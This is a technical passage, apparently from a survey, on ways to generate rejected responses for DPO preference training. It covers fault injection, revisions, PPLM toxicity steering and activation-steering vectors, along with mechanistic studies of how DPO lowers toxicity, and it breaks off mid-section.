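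The reward models also learned less about harm than the table suggests. On 2,000 human-labelled pairs, the 7B harmlessness reward model matched the human choice 52.4% of the time, which was better than RLAIF's 35.6% but hardly better than guessing.

### Asking for a score out of ten

An instruction to be harmful or unhelpful gives little control over how bad the reply will be. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Just Say What You Want*, instead used a number in the prompt to set the reply's quality. They wanted a small model to improve itself without an outside judge, but Mistral-7B was better at writing answers of a given quality than at recognising that quality. When it scored its own answers, it gave about 80% of them 4 out of 5.

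Their prompt for the chosen response asks for a "top-notch response" worth 10 out of 10. The prompt for the rejected response asks for a "good response" worth a lower score. Asked how to keep basil alive indoors, a model might produce these answers:

| Score requested | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| 10 | Put it in your sunniest window, water it when the top of the soil feels dry, and pinch off the tips before it flowers. |
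| 7 | Put it in a sunny window and water it when the soil feels dry. |
| 3 | Give it some light and water. |

Pairing the first answer with the last teaches the model to give specific advice, while pairing the first with the second mainly teaches it to add the tip about pinching. Training on either pair also favors longer answers.

Xu and colleagues gave a preference-trained model three more rounds of training. In each round, the current model wrote new pairs, trained on them, and became the reference model for the next round. They raised the rejected score between rounds, from 3 to 5 and then to 7 according to their results tables, although their description of the method gives 9 for the last round. Mistral-7B's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 21.5% to 23.4%, 24.2% and then 25.9%. With the rejected score fixed at 3, it ended at 23.7%. The 2.2-point advantage comes from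 single runs and isn't much larger than the benchmark's usual standard error. Scores on MT-Bench, a second chat benchmark, were about the same either way.

Their theory gives a less obvious view of what the number does. Let $f(x,y)$ be the true quality of a response, and $\gamma$ a constant for how closely the model follows the requested score $s$. In the simplest case they assume that

$$\pi(y\mid x,s)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{-\gamma(f(x,y)-s)^2}.$$

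They use this to argue that responses written for a score of 10 are better on average. Dividing the distribution for 10 by the one for $s$ shows what the pairs would teach:

$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x,10)}{\pi(y\mid x,s)}=2\gamma(10-s)\,f(x,y)+C.$$

With any rejected score below 10, training favours the same responses, those with higher $f$. Raising $s$ from 3 to 7 only weakens the preference, from $14\gamma$ to $6\gamma$. If the assumption held exactly, the model would therefore learn nothing new from harder pairs, and their benefit would have to come from gentler training in later rounds. Real models probably don't follow it exactly. In the basil example, the answer scored 7 lacks different things from the answer scored 3.

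### Planting a fault in a good answer

Editing a good response gives the most control over how the two responses differ, since most of the text can stay the same. The edit may change a fact, violate a constraint in the prompt, or introduce an error into one step of an argument.

| Edit | Prompt | Chosen response | Rejected response | What the pair teaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False fact | Who wrote *Frankenstein*? | Mary Shelley, who published it in 1818. | Percy Shelley, who published it in 1818. | Name the right author |
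| Broken constraint | Name a planet in one word. | Saturn | Saturn, which has rings. | Keep to the requested length |
| Wrong step | A shirt costs $40 after a 20% discount. What did it cost before? | The discount leaves 80% of the price, and 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50, so it cost $50. | The discount is 20% of 40, which is 8, so it cost $48. | Take the percentage of the original price |

Mathematics suits damaging a good response because a developer can check the starting answer. *Subtle Errors in Reasoning* (2024) samples five solutions to a problem from the model and picks a correct one at random. The model then edits subtle errors into that solution, and DPO trains on the correct and edited versions as a pair. The steps before the error cancel in the gradient, so training concentrates on the point where the solution goes wrong.

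Choosing faults at random from a list can give a dataset more variety. *A Modular Approach for Clinical SLMs Driven by Synthetic Data* (2025), which describes a family of small medical models, used GPT-4o to write a "marginally wrong" version of each good answer, with the fault chosen at random from 12 error types. This produced 130,852 pairs. Because the types include both excessive length and excessive brevity, length is a less reliable sign of the rejected answer across the dataset than within a single pair.

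*SeaPO* (Rao, Liao and colleagues, 2025) prompted the model being trained to damage good answers from UltraFeedback by adding a factual or calculation error, a flaw in the logic, or an invented detail. It mostly used KTO, which learns from individual responses labelled good or bad rather than from pairs. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's average over seven scores from 64.3 to 70.2, compared with 65.7 when using UltraFeedback's own rejected responses. DPO on the damaged answers reached 69.4.

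Much of the gain comes from two of the seven scores, both from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Training with the planted faults raised Llama-3-8B's mean on these two from 44.0 to 60.6 but lowered its mean on the other five from 62.6 to 61.0.

### One fault or many

Rao and colleagues also varied how much damage the edits did. The table splits their results for Qwen2.5-7B into TruthfulQA and the other five benchmarks, which cover mathematics, reasoning, programming and general knowledge. The second column shows how Qwen2.5-72B, acting as a judge, scored the rejected responses.

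| Rejected responses | Judge's score | TruthfulQA | Other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 50.9 | 69.7 |
| UltraFeedback's own | 6.87 | 58.2 | 68.7 |
| Few errors | 7.30 | 56.9 | 70.2 |
| A medium number of errors | 7.05 | 59.2 | 70.7 |
| Many errors | 6.51 | 61.5 | 71.3 |
| Almost entirely wrong | 3.46 | 53.5 | 68.8 |
| One named kind of fault, mixed across the dataset | 6.65 to 6.91 | 65.6 | 72.0 |
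| All three kinds in every answer | – | 57.5 | 73.7 |

The model learned very little from answers that were almost entirely wrong. This agrees with the sampling experiments, in which the worst response in a large batch was rarely the best one to reject. But results improved steadily from few errors to many, so the subtlest damage wasn't the most useful either. Combining all three kinds of fault in each answer gave the best scores outside TruthfulQA. The evidence favours answers that are recognisably wrong but still plausible, and does not show that a single fault is best. It comes from one model, apparently with one run per setting.

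The judge rated answers with a few planted errors above UltraFeedback's ordinary rejected responses. A developer who relied on that judge might well have kept some of the damaged answers as chosen responses. Labels based on the editing procedure avoid this mistake if the edit actually introduced an error.

The number of faults in a rejected response doesn't determine the size of the quality gap, because a single fault can ruin an answer. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) lists the UltraFeedback pairs with the largest score gaps. In one, the user asks for the single reply "OK". The chosen response is "OK." and scores 10, while the rejected one cheerfully offers to help and scores 2. The rejected response's only fault is that it breaks the user's constraint.

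### Improving a poor answer instead

An edit can also improve a response instead of damaging it. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* proposes CLAIR, in which the model's ordinary answer is the rejected response and a stronger model's light revision of it is the chosen one, so the rejected response is on-policy when training begins. The revision can also give the model an example of something it doesn't yet write, whereas damaging a good answer can only give it an example of a fault to avoid.

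In an example from *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, Llama-3-8B-Instruct receives a table of five restaurants and must say how relevant "a restaurant in Paris" is to it. Its answer miscounts the Paris restaurants as two. GPT-4-turbo's revision keeps the outline and corrects the number to three, so training on the pair teaches a model to read the table accurately. But even a light revision brings in some of the reviser's stylistic preferences. This one also adds a remark about the city's "iconic status as a culinary capital" and drops a closing question to the user.

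The experiment used 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts and compared CLAIR with three other ways of making pairs. Overlap in the table is the share of a pair's distinct tokens that appear in both responses. The last two columns give the largest gain at any of 18 checkpoints on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. APO-zero, an alternative to the DPO loss, explicitly raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one.

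| Chosen response | Rejected response | Overlap | Gain with DPO | Gain with APO-zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo's revision (CLAIR) | Llama's answer | 43% | +0.55 | +7.65 |
| Better of two Llama answers | Worse of the two | 39% | +4.00 | +4.65 |
| Better answer from other models | Worse answer from other models | 18% | +1.10 | +0.80 |
| GPT-4-turbo's own answer | Llama's answer | 24% | −5.00 | −1.70 |

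The most informative comparison is between the first and last rows. In both, GPT-4-turbo wrote the chosen response and Llama wrote the rejected one, but training on GPT-4-turbo's revisions helped, while training on its fresh answers did harm. This supports the paper's case for pairs whose two responses differ in few ways.

The gain of 7.65 points is less reliable. It depends on the loss, since CLAIR gained almost nothing on the same test with DPO, and it comes from the checkpoint that scored best on that test. On a second set of MixEval-Hard questions, CLAIR with APO-zero gained 5.95 points, compared with 5.35 for pairs of Llama's own answers. With DPO, CLAIR gained 5.05 points and the pairs of Llama's own answers gained 5.20.

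### Poor replies written by another model

*Aligning with Lived Experience* (Chandra, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to answer people who seek support in Reddit's mental health forums. GPT-4.1 summarised the well-received comments on each post into a chosen response. It also wrote the rejected responses, following a list of 11 harmful kinds of support drawn from psychological research, such as emotional invalidation and misguided positivity. The researchers had first tried to build rejected responses from downvoted comments, but found that downvotes often reflected engagement more than relevance.

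The poor replies added little to supervised fine-tuning on the good ones. The main measure was the share of a model's suggestions that matched advice from the forums.

| Model | Original | After SFT | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-4B Instruct | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| MediPhi-Instruct | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

DPO also made answers drift off topic. On posts about trauma and abuse, Gemma's answers were 3.4% less similar in topic to the chosen responses than the original model's after SFT, and 32.5% less similar after DPO. The gain may be small because chat models already rarely dismiss a distressed user's feelings. The study also didn't count invalidating replies, so it could have missed a drop in them.

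*From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (Nie, Mai and colleagues, 2025) paired statements with their opposites instead of using poor answers. A language model wrote the opposite of each of 594 statements expressing human values, such as the importance of thinking for oneself. To weaken a value, the researchers made the opposing statement the chosen response and the original the rejected one, and kept the usual order for the other nine values. They tested whether the model judged everyday disputes more like someone who cared less about the value. DPO moved the average judgement by 1.13, −3.59 and 0.29 points in three models, where a negative number means a shift in the wrong direction. Simple fine-tuning on numerical ratings of the statements moved it by 5.08, 10.58 and 18.50 points. Training on clearly contrasting statements evidently doesn't guarantee a change in behaviour on other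 tasks.

Artificial rejected responses can work about as well as real ones. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) describes training models to write book reviews in a particular user's style. Most methods gave comparable results whether the rejected reviews were written by a language model or by other users.

### How these methods fail

All these methods assume that the worse response is worse in the intended way. This assumption can fail in four ways, each of which leaves signs in the data.

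| Failure | Signs | Likely effect of training |
|---|---|---|
| The writer won't produce a bad answer | Refusals, warnings or correct answers among the rejected responses | Little change, or a model that refuses less often |
| The writer overacts | Comments about being bad, absurd mistakes, reward accuracy near 100% almost at once | The model avoids a caricature that it never writes |
| The fault is unrealistic | Rejected responses that are very improbable under the plain prompt | The model's real mistakes remain |
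| The edit changes something else | Consistent differences in length, layout or comments | The model learns the surface cue |

Chat models may be especially reluctant to write bad answers because they have learned to be helpful and truthful. Rao and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B check whether each damaged answer contained the requested kind of fault. For each kind, it found the fault in about 43,600 to 47,100 answers. If each check covered all 64,000 prompts in the dataset, more than a quarter of the answers either lacked the fault or contained one that the checker missed. The 7B model also had a lower average when a weaker model planted the errors, scoring 66.4 with the 1.5B version of Qwen2.5 and 71.0 with the 72B version.

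A second model can filter out edits that fail to introduce the intended error. *FormalRx* (2026) uses this check on deliberate errors in formal mathematics, though not for preference training. Claude Sonnet 4 produced 70,000 faulty statements, of which about 56,000 compiled, and another model confirmed the intended error in 52,521.

Models asked for a response of a certain quality can overact, and this often shows in their wording. When Xu and colleagues asked models for a perfect answer, the models sometimes introduced it as a "10-score answer". The researchers searched for such phrases and discarded the responses containing them, because the phrases would have made it easy to tell chosen responses from rejected ones.

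Realism is harder to check by reading, but *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) tests it directly. The researchers collected wrong steps that their models made unprompted, drew 10,000 artificial errors at the same point in each solution, and found that the exact mistake was nearly always among them. Training on the artificial errors still failed to teach the models to correct themselves, so realistic faults do not guarantee success. For free-form text, where exact matches are rare, a developer can compare the average log-probability per token of the rejected responses with that of the model's ordinary answers, with both measured under the plain prompt.

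An edit can also have no effect on the quality it was meant to lower. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a survey of public DPO datasets, found that the two responses in one set of programming pairs often differed only in whether the code had inline comments. A model trained on those pairs would learn to add comments but would learn nothing about whether the code works.

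## Steering continuations with a classifier: the toxicity experiments

Prompting for a worse response works only if the model follows the instruction. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, was not trained to follow instructions, and a chat model may refuse to write anything offensive. Changing a model's activations as it writes avoids both problems.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used this approach to find out what DPO changes inside a model. They trained the model to avoid toxic text, meaning text that is insulting or obscene. For each prompt, the chosen response was the model's unsteered continuation, and the rejected response was a continuation that a classifier had steered towards toxicity.

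### Building the pairs

The pairs came from GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters. The procedure had four steps:

1. Lee and colleagues trained a toxicity classifier on 561,808 comments with toxic or non-toxic labels. This classifier, called a probe, averages the final layer's activations over all tokens, multiplies each number in the average by a learned weight, and turns the sum into a probability. It was right about 94% of the held-out comments.
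2. They took sentences from Wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, as prompts.
3. GPT-2 continued each prompt by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. This continuation is the chosen response.
4. GPT-2 continued the same prompt again while the probe steered it towards toxicity. This continuation is the rejected response.

For a sentence about a bridge, the chosen response might describe its construction and the rejected one might insult its engineers.

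The procedure produced 24,576 pairs. DPO training used $\beta=0.1$, a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and a batch size of four. The validation loss stopped improving after about 6,700 pairs.

### Steering one token at a time

The steering method comes from Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models* (PPLM). They wanted text with a chosen attribute $a$, such as a topic or a sentiment, without retraining the language model. By Bayes' rule,

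$$p(x\mid a)\propto p(x)\,p(a\mid x),$$

so an ordinary language model, which supplies $p(x)$, and a small classifier, which supplies $p(a\mid x)$, together define the text they wanted. Sampling from this product directly is impractical, and PPLM approximates it by adjusting the model's activations before each token.

A transformer stores two vectors, a key and a value, for every earlier token at every layer, and uses them to compute the next token. PPLM changes only this store, written $H_t$. For each new token, the method works as follows:

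1. The model reads the text so far and computes probabilities for the next token, as usual.
2. The classifier estimates how likely the text is to have the attribute. The next token doesn't exist yet, so the model feeds in an average of the possible tokens' embeddings (the vectors that represent them), weighted by their probabilities.
3. A backward pass computes the gradient of $\log p(a\mid x)$, which shows how a small change to each stored number would affect the classifier's estimate. PPLM moves the stored numbers a short way along this gradient and repeats the update several times.
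4. The model computes the next-token probabilities again from the shifted store.
5. PPLM draws the next token from a blend of the shifted and the ordinary probabilities, and the process starts again.

If $\Delta H_t$ is the total shift, each update is

$$\Delta H_t\leftarrow\Delta H_t+\alpha\,\frac{\nabla\log p(a\mid H_t+\Delta H_t)}{\lVert\nabla\log p(a\mid H_t+\Delta H_t)\rVert^{\gamma}},$$

where the gradient is with respect to $\Delta H_t$, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the method normalises the gradient. Lee and colleagues used $\alpha=0.4$ and $\gamma=1$. A fixed steering vector would add the same direction at every token, whereas PPLM computes a new shift each time.

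Dathathri and colleagues also used a toxicity classifier, but to steer GPT-2 away from toxic text, whereas Lee and colleagues steered toward it. On prompts designed to provoke toxic text, Dathathri and colleagues' steering reduced the share of toxic continuations from 63.6% to 4.6%.

### Keeping the text fluent

Following the classifier alone soon produces nonsense that scores highly, so PPLM has two safeguards. The first is to include in the gradient a penalty on the KL divergence between the shifted and the ordinary next-token probabilities. Dathathri and colleagues recommend a weight of 0.01 for this penalty, while Lee and colleagues used 0.1.

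The second safeguard is the blend in step 5. If $\tilde p$ is the shifted distribution and $p$ the ordinary one, PPLM samples from

$$q(x_{t+1})\propto\tilde p(x_{t+1})^{g}\,p(x_{t+1})^{1-g}.$$

Values of $g$ between 0.8 and 0.95 work well in practice. Suppose steering raises a word's probability from 0.0001 to 0.2. Its weight in the blend before normalisation is 0.044 with $g=0.8$ and 0.137 with $g=0.95$. Lee and colleagues used 0.95, so words that were unlikely before steering kept most of the probability it gave them.

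These safeguards don't remove all the damage. When Dathathri and colleagues steered single samples towards positive or negative sentiment, the share with the intended sentiment rose from 19.3% to 39.6%, but people's fluency ratings fell from 3.54 to 2.79 out of 5. Perplexity under another language model hardly changed (42.1 to 41.8), so a developer who checked only perplexity would have missed the loss. Drawing several steered samples, discarding repetitive ones and keeping the one with the best classifier score raised the fluency rating to 3.29. Lee and colleagues don't describe any such selection for their rejected responses.

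Steering is also slow. Dathathri and colleagues used 3 to 10 updates per token, and Lee and colleagues list 50. Each update needs a forward and a backward pass, while greedy decoding needs only one forward pass per token. If a backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, 50 updates take roughly 150 times as much compute per token as greedy decoding. That is practical for short continuations from GPT-2 but not for long answers from a large model.

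### What the pairs hold constant

As with opposing prompts, one model writes both responses. Steering also works without an instruction, so the rejected response contains no comments about being bad on purpose.

The DPO formula from Pan and colleagues shows how narrow the intended lesson is. Suppose that the chosen responses were random samples from the reference model and that PPLM sampled perfectly from its target. The rejected distribution would then be $\pi_l(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,p(a\mid x,y)$, where $a$ is toxicity. Substituting this into the formula gives

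$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,p(a\mid x,y)^{-1/\beta}.$$

Training would reweight each response only by its toxicity score. In the ideal case, the model therefore learns from the pairs to avoid only what the classifier detects.

The actual pairs depart from this ideal in several ways, starting with decoding. The chosen responses are decoded greedily, while Lee and colleagues list sampling from the ten most likely tokens at temperature 1 for PPLM. The chosen text is therefore more predictable even without steering, and DPO can lower its loss by making the model favour its most probable tokens more strongly. Taken literally, the formula would give a policy that writes only the greedy continuation. Sampling both responses with the same settings would remove this difference.

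Steering may also make some rejected responses clumsy or repetitive, in which case the pairs also train the model against clumsy text. That may be harmless or even useful, but it makes it harder to attribute changes inside the model to toxicity alone. Lee and colleagues did not train on a control with rejected responses steered towards a harmless topic under the same PPLM settings. Such a control would show how much of the effect comes from the steering itself.

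The classifier can also respond to subjects that often occur in toxic comments. Lee and colleagues note that one of the main directions among GPT-2's toxicity-promoting vectors was strongly gendered, which they attribute to the dataset and the model. Steering towards toxicity could therefore make the rejected responses mention women more often, and training on those responses could make the model avoid mentioning women as well as using abusive language.

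### Results in GPT-2 and Llama 2

Lee and colleagues tested the models on 1,199 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that tend to draw extremely toxic continuations. Perspective API, an automated toxicity detector, scored the continuations from 0 to 1. The researchers also measured general language quality, using perplexity on Wikitext-2 and an F1 score for the overlap between a model's continuation of a Wikipedia sentence and the actual continuation.

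| Model | Toxicity | Perplexity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium, original | 0.453 | 21.7 | 0.193 |
| GPT-2 medium, after DPO | 0.208 | 23.34 | 0.195 |
| Llama 2 7B, original | 0.359 | 6.095 | 0.227 |
| Llama 2 7B, after DPO | 0.138 | 6.587 | 0.194 |

Toxicity fell by more than half in both models, and perplexity rose by about 8%. The effect carried over from the encyclopaedic sentences used as training prompts to a very different kind of prompt. However, the quality tests used Wikipedia text like the training prompts, so they may have missed damage to other kinds of writing.

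Llama 2's F1 may have dropped because its chosen responses in training came from GPT-2, a much weaker model. The paper names only GPT-2 as the source of the pairs, and Llama 2's final F1 of 0.194 is almost exactly the same as GPT-2's, though that could be a coincidence.

### Avoiding the toxic components

To find out how toxicity fell, Lee and colleagues looked at the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time. A block contains thousands of neurons, each with two vectors. The key vector $k_i$ determines how strongly neuron $i$ responds to the current activations $x$, and the value vector $v_i$ is what the neuron adds to them:

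$$\text{MLP}(x)=\sum_i m_i v_i,\qquad m_i=\sigma(k_i\cdot x).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the block's activation function, not the logistic function of the DPO loss. Some value vectors make particular words more likely. Lee and colleagues selected the 128 value vectors closest in direction to the probe's weights, and many of them promoted swear words, insults or sexual terms.

DPO left these vectors almost unchanged. Nearly every set of parameters had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original values, but the toxic neurons responded less. In GPT-2, small changes in earlier layers added up and shifted the activations consistently, out of the regions where the toxic neurons respond.

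The shift came from inactive neurons, which GPT-2's activation function gives a small negative output instead of zero. After DPO, the value vectors of many of these neurons had moved slightly in the direction opposite to the overall shift, and multiplying by a negative output reversed that movement. For example, a neuron with an output of −0.1 whose value vector moves by −0.001 along some direction contributes +0.0001 along it, so ten thousand such neurons together contribute 1.

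Llama 2 did not show this pattern. Its MLP blocks set each neuron's strength by multiplying two terms, one of which acts as a gate. DPO lowered both terms for the most toxic vectors.

Because the toxic components remain in both models, small later changes to a trained model can bring much of the toxicity back.

*Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) found that detoxifying multilingual models with DPO in English also made them less toxic in other languages. It attributes this to toxic neurons that work across languages. These neurons may help explain the effect, although most of that analysis used a single model, mGPT-1.3B.

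### How much the toxic neurons matter

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) used activation patching to test whether the drop in the toxic neurons' activity causes the drop in toxicity. They set selected neurons in the original model to their average outputs after DPO and changed nothing else. If those neurons explained the effect of DPO, toxicity should have fallen about as far as it did with DPO.

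They reused the 24,576 pairs and trained four models. The toxicity scores in the table come from a different detector, so they are not comparable with those above. The last column converts the reported log-perplexities into percentages.

| Model | Original toxicity | After DPO | 256 most toxic neurons patched | Four groups patched | Rise in perplexity with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 7% |
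| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 112% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 72% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 28% |

Patching the toxic neurons reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral, and about 3% or less in the other two models. Toxic neurons therefore explain DPO's effect poorly, even in GPT-2, where they explain it best.

Yang and colleagues instead found small changes across all MLP neurons. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of neurons pushed less in the toxic direction, while the rest pushed more. The fall in toxicity was the net result of these opposing changes.

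The neurons that pushed less towards toxicity after DPO fall by definition into four groups, according to whether the value vector pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether the neuron's original output was positive or negative. Patching all four groups reproduced 85% to 121% of DPO's effect. It could exceed DPO's effect because it left out the neurons that DPO had shifted towards toxicity.

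The earlier account is still right that the toxic vectors stay in place and that DPO spreads small changes across the model. But the shift in activations seems to lower toxicity mostly in ways other than silencing the most toxic neurons.

The perplexity results suggest that training on another model's pairs can harm language quality. Yang and colleagues added a KL penalty to prevent such harm, but while perplexity worsened only slightly for GPT-2, which generated the pairs, it worsened much more for the other three models, for which the pairs were off-policy. The origin of the pairs is only one possible cause, because the learning rate was ten times that of Lee and colleagues and the strength of the penalty varied by model. F1 stayed almost the same in all four models, including Llama 3.1, which weakens the idea that GPT-2's pairs caused the drop in F1 for Llama 2.

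Yang and colleagues also lowered toxicity without training. They changed the outputs of 55% of the neurons by 1%, choosing the direction of each change by how the neuron's value vector aligned with a toxicity probe. This reduced toxicity as much as or more than DPO in every model, though F1 scores were somewhat lower. Preference pairs may be unnecessary for traits that a linear probe can detect.

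### Editing the weights instead

In *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024) edited a model's weights directly, using pairs of toxic and non-toxic texts. They assume that the activations for the two texts in a pair share a part representing their common context. Subtracting one set of activations from the other cancels that part, much as shared tokens cancel in the DPO gradient.

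Their method, ProFS, has three steps. It computes these differences at each of the layers it edits and removes the direction associated with common words such as "and". It then uses singular value decomposition, which finds the directions that account for most of the variation, and keeps the top few as the toxic directions. Finally, it removes those directions from the MLP value weights:

$$W_{\text{edited}}=(I-P_{\text{toxic}})\,W_{\text{original}},$$

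where $P_{\text{toxic}}$ is the matrix that projects onto the toxic directions.

In GPT-2, the first two directions corresponded to swear words and insults, but the next two to general topics, including world politics. Even matched texts therefore differed in more than toxicity. ProFS can leave the topic directions unchanged, whereas DPO has no step that separates them from toxicity.

Uppaal and colleagues report that ProFS needs orders of magnitude less data than DPO and handles wrong labels better. They describe it as a denoised version of a single DPO step. The first DPO update adds up the differences from all the pairs in a batch, including accidental ones, while ProFS keeps only the main directions. They base this description on a simplified logistic model, and it covers only one step, while Lee and colleagues trained for about 1,700 steps.

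### The claim of a single direction

A more sweeping account appeared in December 2025. Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *D-STEER*, argue that DPO mainly adds one vector to a model's activations. Their argument starts from the final activations $h$ and the output embeddings $e_y$, the vectors that the model compares with $h$ to score each possible token $y$. If both responses are single tokens, the normalising constant cancels and

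$$\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi(y_l\mid x)=\langle h,\,e_{y_w}-e_{y_l}\rangle.$$

For a single token, the DPO gradient then pushes $h$ along $e_{y_w}-e_{y_l}$. With longer responses, the activations differ once the texts diverge, and the normalising constants no longer cancel. The direction also depends on the pair, so one direction can work for all prompts only if the pairs differ in similar ways.

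The experiments offer some independent support. Raina and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on two public datasets of assistant conversations and measured how the final activations changed for each held-out prompt. Cosine similarities between the changes and their average were mostly 0.92 to 0.96. In a matrix of the changes, the second singular value was typically less than a tenth of the first, which is what they mean by a low-rank shift.

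This shows a strong common component but not where it comes from. The starting model had no chat training, so a general move towards an assistant's tone could shift every prompt in much the same way. The paper also uses the same symbol for the average change and the embedding difference in the derivation, which are different quantities. With a cosine of 0.92, about 15% of the squared change lies outside the common direction, and that part may contain what is specific to each prompt.

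Small changes in thousands of neurons can add up to a shift in a single direction. Lee and colleagues had already observed a consistent shift in GPT-2. But in all four models that Yang and colleagues tested, subtracting the probe's direction from the final layer lowered toxicity less than DPO did. This result limits the claim but doesn't refute it, because the probe's direction may not be the one that DPO uses.

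### Whether the finding belongs to DPO or to the pairs

Lee and colleagues suggest that the weight changes are small because the KL term in preference training discourages large departures from the original model. Their low learning rate could be a simpler explanation. Their optimiser, RMSprop, moves a typical weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so 1,700 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ can move it by only about 0.002, even if every step goes in the same direction. Another training method with these settings might change the weights just as little. However, Yang and colleagues found similarly small changes at a higher learning rate, so the learning rate may not fully explain them.

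The main reason training suppresses toxic text without adding anything new is probably that the chosen responses in the pairs are what GPT-2 already writes. The toxicity results are therefore weak evidence of how DPO teaches a model something new, such as humour.

Whether a model bypasses its toxic components seems to depend on the training method as well. ProFS uses the same kind of contrast but removes toxic directions from the weights, so using clean pairs doesn't mean a model has to keep them. Raina and colleagues' results also suggest that DPO produces a shared shift with ordinary human-labelled pairs, though they measured it mainly in the final activations rather than in the components that promote toxicity.

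To separate these causes, researchers would have to train one model with DPO on both the steered pairs and a less controlled set of toxic and non-toxic responses, and then fine-tune it on the chosen responses alone at the same learning rate. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues made these comparisons.

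## Adding a direction to the activations to generate the rejected response

Steering with a classifier takes dozens of backward passes for every token. Computing one direction in advance and adding it to the activations at each token takes less compute. The same direction can be used for both responses in a pair, since adding it should make a response better and subtracting it should make the response worse.

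Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a whole preference dataset this way in *ICON2*. They fine-tuned two base models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, on 200,000 chat conversations, then had each model write both the prompts and the responses.

### From two system prompts to a steering vector

The direction comes from pairs of opposing system prompts. For honesty, one prompt is "You are an honest assistant" and the other is "You are a dishonest assistant". Two more pairs cover harmlessness and helpfulness. A fourth, called general, uses longer prompts that list many qualities at once, such as truthful, safe and interesting against fabricated, dangerous and boring. Each pair gives its own direction, in five steps:

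1. The developer takes 1,024 instructions from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset.
2. The model reads each instruction twice, once after the positive system prompt and once after the negative one. It doesn't write an answer.
3. The developer records the activations of the last token at every layer. Each token can draw only on the text before it, so the last token is the only one whose activations can reflect the whole input.
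4. The developer subtracts the activations under the negative prompt from those under the positive one.
5. For each layer, principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which these differences are most spread out. This first principal component is the steering vector.

For instruction $i$, criterion $c$ and layer $l$, the difference in step 4 is

$$v_{i,c}^{l}=h_{i,c}^{l,+}-h_{i,c}^{l,-},$$

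where $h^{+}$ and $h^{-}$ are the activations under the positive and negative prompts. Write $u_c^l$ for the steering vector that PCA extracts from all the $v_{i,c}^l$. It has length 1.

Suppose that activations had only two dimensions and that three instructions gave the differences (4, 1), (4, 0) and (4, −1). All three point mainly along the first axis, so the steering vector should be (1, 0). PCA gives that vector if applied directly to the differences. But standard PCA first subtracts their average, (4, 0), which leaves (0, 1), (0, 0) and (0, −1). The first component is then (0, 1), which describes how the instructions differ from one another and is useless for steering. One remedy is to reverse the sign of a random half of the differences, so that their average is close to zero and subtracting it changes little. Chen and colleagues don't specify how they handled this.

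The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, so PCA could equally return (−1, 0). A developer has to check which way the vector points, because the wrong sign would swap the chosen and rejected responses.

This method uses only the difference between the model's activations on the two prompts, so the model doesn't need to obey the negative one. A chat model that would refuse to act as "a harmful assistant" may still process that prompt differently from the harmless version. The wording still matters. For example, the negative prompt for helpfulness is "You are a helpless assistant", which describes an assistant that can't cope more than one that gives poor help.

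The choice of instructions hardly affects the vector. Chen and colleagues compared vectors from all of Alpaca with vectors from 1,000 of its instructions and from two other datasets, and every cosine similarity was above 0.998. But the same two system prompts precede every instruction, so the differences should be similar whatever instruction follows. The high similarity therefore doesn't show that the vector represents honesty or helpfulness.

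### Writing the pair

To get prompts, Chen and colleagues gave the model its chat template up to the point where a user's message would begin and let it continue. The model wrote a million English instructions, and the researchers kept 100,000. They scored each instruction by how far its own activations $h_i^l$ pointed along each steering vector, averaged over the $N$ layers:

$$\text{consistency}_{i,c}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N} h_i^{l}\cdot u_c^{l}.$$

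An instruction's final score is its highest score on any of the four criteria, and that criterion determines which vector steers the responses. Ideally, a request for sorting code would score highest on helpfulness, and a question about a recent phone's model number would score highest on honesty, because a model may invent an answer.

The model then answers each instruction twice. At every token and at each layer from 10 to 20, the method replaces the activations $z^l$ with

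$$\hat z^{\,l}=z^{l}+\gamma\,u_c^{l}.$$

The strength $\gamma$ is 0.1 for the chosen response and −0.05 for the rejected one. In the two-dimensional example, an activation of (2, 3) becomes (2.1, 3) for the chosen response and (1.95, 3) for the rejected one. Only the coordinate along the steering vector changes. The shift at one layer is small, but each layer takes the previous layer's shifted activations as input, so the effect can accumulate.

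Neither system prompt is present at this stage. The researchers used 98,000 of the pairs for one epoch of DPO with $\beta=0.1$ and kept the rest for validation.

### Choosing the strength and the layers

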